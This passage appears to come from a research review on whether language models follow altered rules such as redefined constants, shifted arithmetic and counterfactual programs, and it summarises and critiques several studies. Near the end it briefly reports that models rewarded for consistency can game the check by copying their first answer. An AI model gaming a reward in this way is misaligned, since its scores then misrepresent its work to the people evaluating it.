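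A shift of 13 is by far the most common in web text, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. It is also the hardest to undo step by step, because a solver can go round the alphabet in either direction. Undoing a shift of 25 takes one step forward, while undoing a shift of 13 takes 13 steps either way. Accuracy should therefore peak at 13 if models rely on memory, but be lowest there if they reason step by step and sometimes make mistakes. If models favor familiar text, they should recover common words such as "mariner" more often than nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

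GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed all three patterns when they wrote out their steps. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, but it spiked at 13. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the hidden word was.

GPT-4 averaged 32% across all the shifts but was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic and its difficulty came from something about letters. It may have struggled to find the letter a given number of places away, the skill researchers argued about in the scrambled-alphabet puzzles. It may also have favored familiar words, which the number version removes as well.

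### Larger models and redefined symbols

If learned associations compete with the prompt, a model that has learned them more thoroughly might do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its 99 submissions and 11 winners.

In a winning task called Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to choose 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. In another, Memo Trap, it has to finish the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". For both tasks, the organisers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options instead of asking for a written answer, so the model had no chance to reason first.

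In every family of models, the smallest scored above chance (50%) on Redefine, and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest scored at or below chance. GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap, and lower than any GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar trend in programming. When a Python program swaps the names of two built-in functions, larger models more strongly prefer code that uses the names with their usual meanings.

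The organisers picked the winning tasks because larger models did worse on them, so the contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The trend also doesn't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. Scores fell with size and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, and rose throughout on one. On the other four, including Redefine, they kept falling, but the table shows that a single solved example changed this.

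| PaLM on Redefine | 1B weights | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| One example with written steps | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

The largest model's 44.1% is below chance, which suggests it leaned towards the ordinary meaning rather than merely being confused by the instruction. The example that raised its score to 65.3% asked for the first digit of "998+109" read as text. That digit is 9, whereas the first digit of the sum, 1,107, is 1. The example can't have taught the model much about mathematical symbols, so it more likely showed the model that it should take unusual instructions literally. This fits the explanation that the usual rule competes with the new one better than the explanation that the model repeats stored answers.

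Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as using the ordinary meaning of π. They think small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and the largest models can ignore it. This explanation doesn't fit Redefine well, because the smallest PaLM scored 71.5%, well above the 50% expected by chance. It may have chosen 4 because 462 was in the prompt and its association between π and 3 was weak. If so, some of the decline with size occurs because small models got the right answer without applying the new definition.

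In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to 15 constants and a range of units. For example, they set π to 4.5, 500 or −10, or swapped it with another constant. Larger models again returned to the memorised values more often and declined to answer less often. Changing the prompt style affected how often models returned to the memorised values but didn't prevent it.

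Some of their questions have no clear right answer, though. One redefines π and then asks for the Earth's surface area. Redefining π doesn't change the Earth's size, so the true area is a reasonable answer. Another redefines zero and asks for the limit of sin(x)/x as x approaches 0. Larger models may know more of the true answers, which would make them look more rigid on such questions. A question such as "What is π multiplied by 3?" doesn't have this problem.

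Newer models can overcome strong associations, at least in short problems, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when familiar operators swapped meanings. But the associations remain. In the 2026 riddle study, models answered without extended reasoning, and those that could recite a riddle were less likely to solve its edited version. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a model will follow a new rule, because training in reasoning and the time available to reason also matter.

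### How one model adds an unexpected 1

Researchers can also look for the causes inside a model. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every answer is one too high. The model is given examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and has to complete 3+3=. The right answer is 7, rather than the default 6. All six models they tested improved with more examples, and two, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, were almost perfect with eight examples.

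In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. To find out which heads matter, the researchers ran Google's Gemma-2 9B on two prompts, one with ordinary sums and one with off-by-one sums. They then replaced a head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run. If the model's preference moved from 7, the off-by-one answer, back towards 6, the ordinary answer, that head had been carrying part of the extra 1.

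The heads they found suggest that the model works like this:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model works out the ordinary answer, 2, and expects it to come next.
2. The next number is 3. One group of heads looks back from the 3 to the equals sign and records the mismatch.
3. At the last equals sign, after "3+3", the model works out 6. A second group of heads looks back at the answers in the examples, picks up the recorded mismatch and adds 1.
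4. A third group, in the last two layers, combines the available information to produce 7.

The heads that add 1 work in combination. One makes the number just above the ordinary answer more likely, another makes the ordinary answer less likely, and a third makes all higher digits more likely. To check this, Ye and colleagues inserted the combined output of nine heads into a different prompt, in which the model only had to repeat a number. This made the model more likely to give the next number up.

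With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with those from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

In this model, the default answer is an intermediate step toward the altered answer. If the correction fails, the model gives the default answer, even though it can both add and shift a number by 1. A model that gives a default answer may therefore have recognized the new rule and have a method for applying it.

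The same six heads were active in base-8 addition. The model appears to add in base 10 and then correct the result, which requires detecting when a correction is needed. The researchers gave it 100 prompts of each of three kinds, with 32 solved examples per prompt.

| Last digits add up to | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Handled correctly | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
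| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16% | 68% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14% | 83% |

The two answers are the same in the first row, so those sums aren't discriminating items. Gemma failed on most of the discriminating ones, usually by giving the default answer. In another 16% of the sums in the second row, it corrected only the left-hand digit. When the six heads' output was replaced, Gemma left all 300 answers uncorrected. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma can infer a simple shift from examples but struggles to infer one that applies only under certain conditions.

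The researchers found this circuit using a prompt that gave examples but didn't state the rule, and the model answered immediately. A reasoning model that writes down each carry might work quite differently, and a written instruction might act through other heads. The researchers found similar heads in three other models, though less clearly in one. They say their circuit is incomplete, and they don't claim that it covers rules other than shifts.

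### Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics

Training could make the default rule harder to set aside, or it could give a model a more general method. The two Qwen2.5 models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* were trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems. Rules that contradict fact lowered accuracy by 34 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 28 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that the models recite rather than reason.

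The three errors the researchers print are all default answers. One problem changes the rule for counting a number's divisors. The usual method is to write the number as a product of primes, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, it has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. Under the altered rule, the solver adds instead of multiplying and gets 5. The model found the exponents correctly, then multiplied and answered 6. It got every step right except the one that had changed, which looks like competition. But the researchers don't report how many of the other errors were default answers.

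Another of the three errors is debatable. The problem puts subtraction before multiplication and asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. The answer key gives 3, which comes from reading 3x − 2 as 3 × (x − 2). Treating 3x as a single quantity gives 1, which was the model's answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems and their solutions. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If those 50 are typical, faulty problems can explain only a small part of the 34-point drop.

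A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't test the models on the altered problems before reinforcement learning. The drop from 74.8% to 41.2% therefore doesn't show whether training helped or harmed the 7-billion-parameter model, which might have scored 30% or 50% on those problems beforehand.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that reinforcement learning wasn't teaching the models individual answers. The researchers used it to train one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on the training problems in MATH and another on the test problems, then tested both on the test problems. They repeated this with supervised fine-tuning, which here trained the model to reproduce the given answers without any working.

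| Training method | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Supervised, answers only | 23.6% | 64.2% |

Seeing the test problems in advance raised scores by about 41 points with supervised training but did not raise them with reinforcement learning. Answers memorized during reinforcement learning are therefore unlikely to cause the failures under altered rules. The model could still have learned a method that assumes the ordinary rule.

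The benefits of reinforcement learning also shrank on less familiar problems. The researchers trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The larger model's accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the closest group but fell by 2.5 points on the furthest. They call this harmful, but each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems. The steady decline across the groups is more convincing than the loss on the last one. All these problems followed the ordinary rules, so the models might have gained even less under altered ones.

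### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on unfamiliar kinds of program. Their "counterfactual" questions are causal what-ifs rather than altered rules. In one sample program, a hidden number r is between 2 and 8. If the input x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise.

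Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10, and the model is asked what it would have returned if x had been 20. The model has to work backwards from the −4 to find that r is 6, then run the program with the new input to get 6 × 20 = 120. Python's usual rules still apply, so the experiment tests whether a learned strategy transfers to new program structures.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on programs built from if–else choices like these. In supervised training, the models learned to reproduce solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, they received a reward only when their final answers were exactly right. Some questions have several possible answers, so the table gives the share of questions for which the model listed all the correct answers and no others.

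| 7-billion model | If–else (trained) | Longer if–else | Several hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| After supervised training | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better in every column. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, gives a cleaner comparison because supervised training scored higher than reinforcement learning on the kind of program the model had practised (44.4% against 20.2%). Reinforcement learning still scored higher on all three unfamiliar kinds, so its advantage there can't come only from having learned the practised task better.

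Vashishtha and colleagues say that supervised training lowers accuracy outside the training distribution. In the programming tests, it did so only for while loops, by about a point. The trained models did better than the originals on longer programs and on tests with several hidden numbers. The claim holds better for maths word problems, where supervised training consistently failed to transfer and reinforcement learning helped.

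The gains from reinforcement learning were also limited. It more than doubled the score on while loops, to 8.1%, but o4-mini scored 74.4% without this training. The researchers then had o4-mini rate the models' written reasoning separately for strategy and for accurate calculation. Models trained by reinforcement learning had the best strategy ratings on every kind of program, but their calculation ratings dropped sharply on while loops and on programs with several hidden numbers, so their remaining errors seem to be mostly calculation mistakes.

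The nearest equivalent with altered rules is the MatheMagic experiment, which trained a model on eight alterations and tested it on an unseen ninth. The model improved when the ninth was negation but got worse when it was swapping digits. Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning would be useful, since neither *Rethinking RL Evaluation* nor *Executable Counterfactuals* trained a model on some altered rules and tested it on others.

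### Changing a question and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) introduces double counterfactual consistency, a method meant to improve reasoning about changed questions without an answer key. The model answers a question, changes it and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match. For example, a model might add 27 and 62 in base 10 and get 89, switch to base 9 and get 100, then switch back and get 89.

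The check uses only the first and third answers, so it can miss the failure that altered-rule tests are meant to detect. A model that ignores the switch to base 9 would answer 89 three times and pass. The model also writes all three answers in one reply, so it can copy its first answer as the third. Lin and colleagues warn that models can learn this shortcut when they are rewarded for consistency. They stop training early to limit it, and suggest running the three steps separately where the risk matters more.

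They used the check to have the model try again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. They also rewarded agreement in reinforcement learning. They tested both methods on small Llama, Phi and Qwen models, using altered versions of GSM8K and of CruxEval, a set of questions about short Python functions.

GSM8K problems were altered in two ways: by adding a condition that changes the calculation, or by adding irrelevant details. Both uses of the check generally raised accuracy on both kinds of altered problem, compared with asking directly or giving two solved examples. Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant details, apparently because the solved examples disrupted their usual reasoning, but they improved when the prompt had only instructions. On the original GSM8K, there was little or no gain. On CruxEval, where the alteration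 replaced a piece of text in the program with random characters, Llama models improved but the others got worse.

Some failures came from the procedure itself. In one reply after training, Llama 3.2 3B treated 55 as at least 63. It then repeated the change it had made to the question when it should have undone it. Small models may make too many errors to benefit from a method with three rounds of reasoning.

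These gains don't show that the method helps with new kinds of alteration, because the solved examples in the prompts had the same kind of alteration as the test questions. In the reinforcement-learning version, the models trained on the test questions themselves, though without the answers. Irrelevant details and random characters change the input rather than the rules, and only the added condition comes close to an altered rule. A stronger test would use examples with added conditions and measure accuracy on a different kind of alteration, such as sums in base 9.
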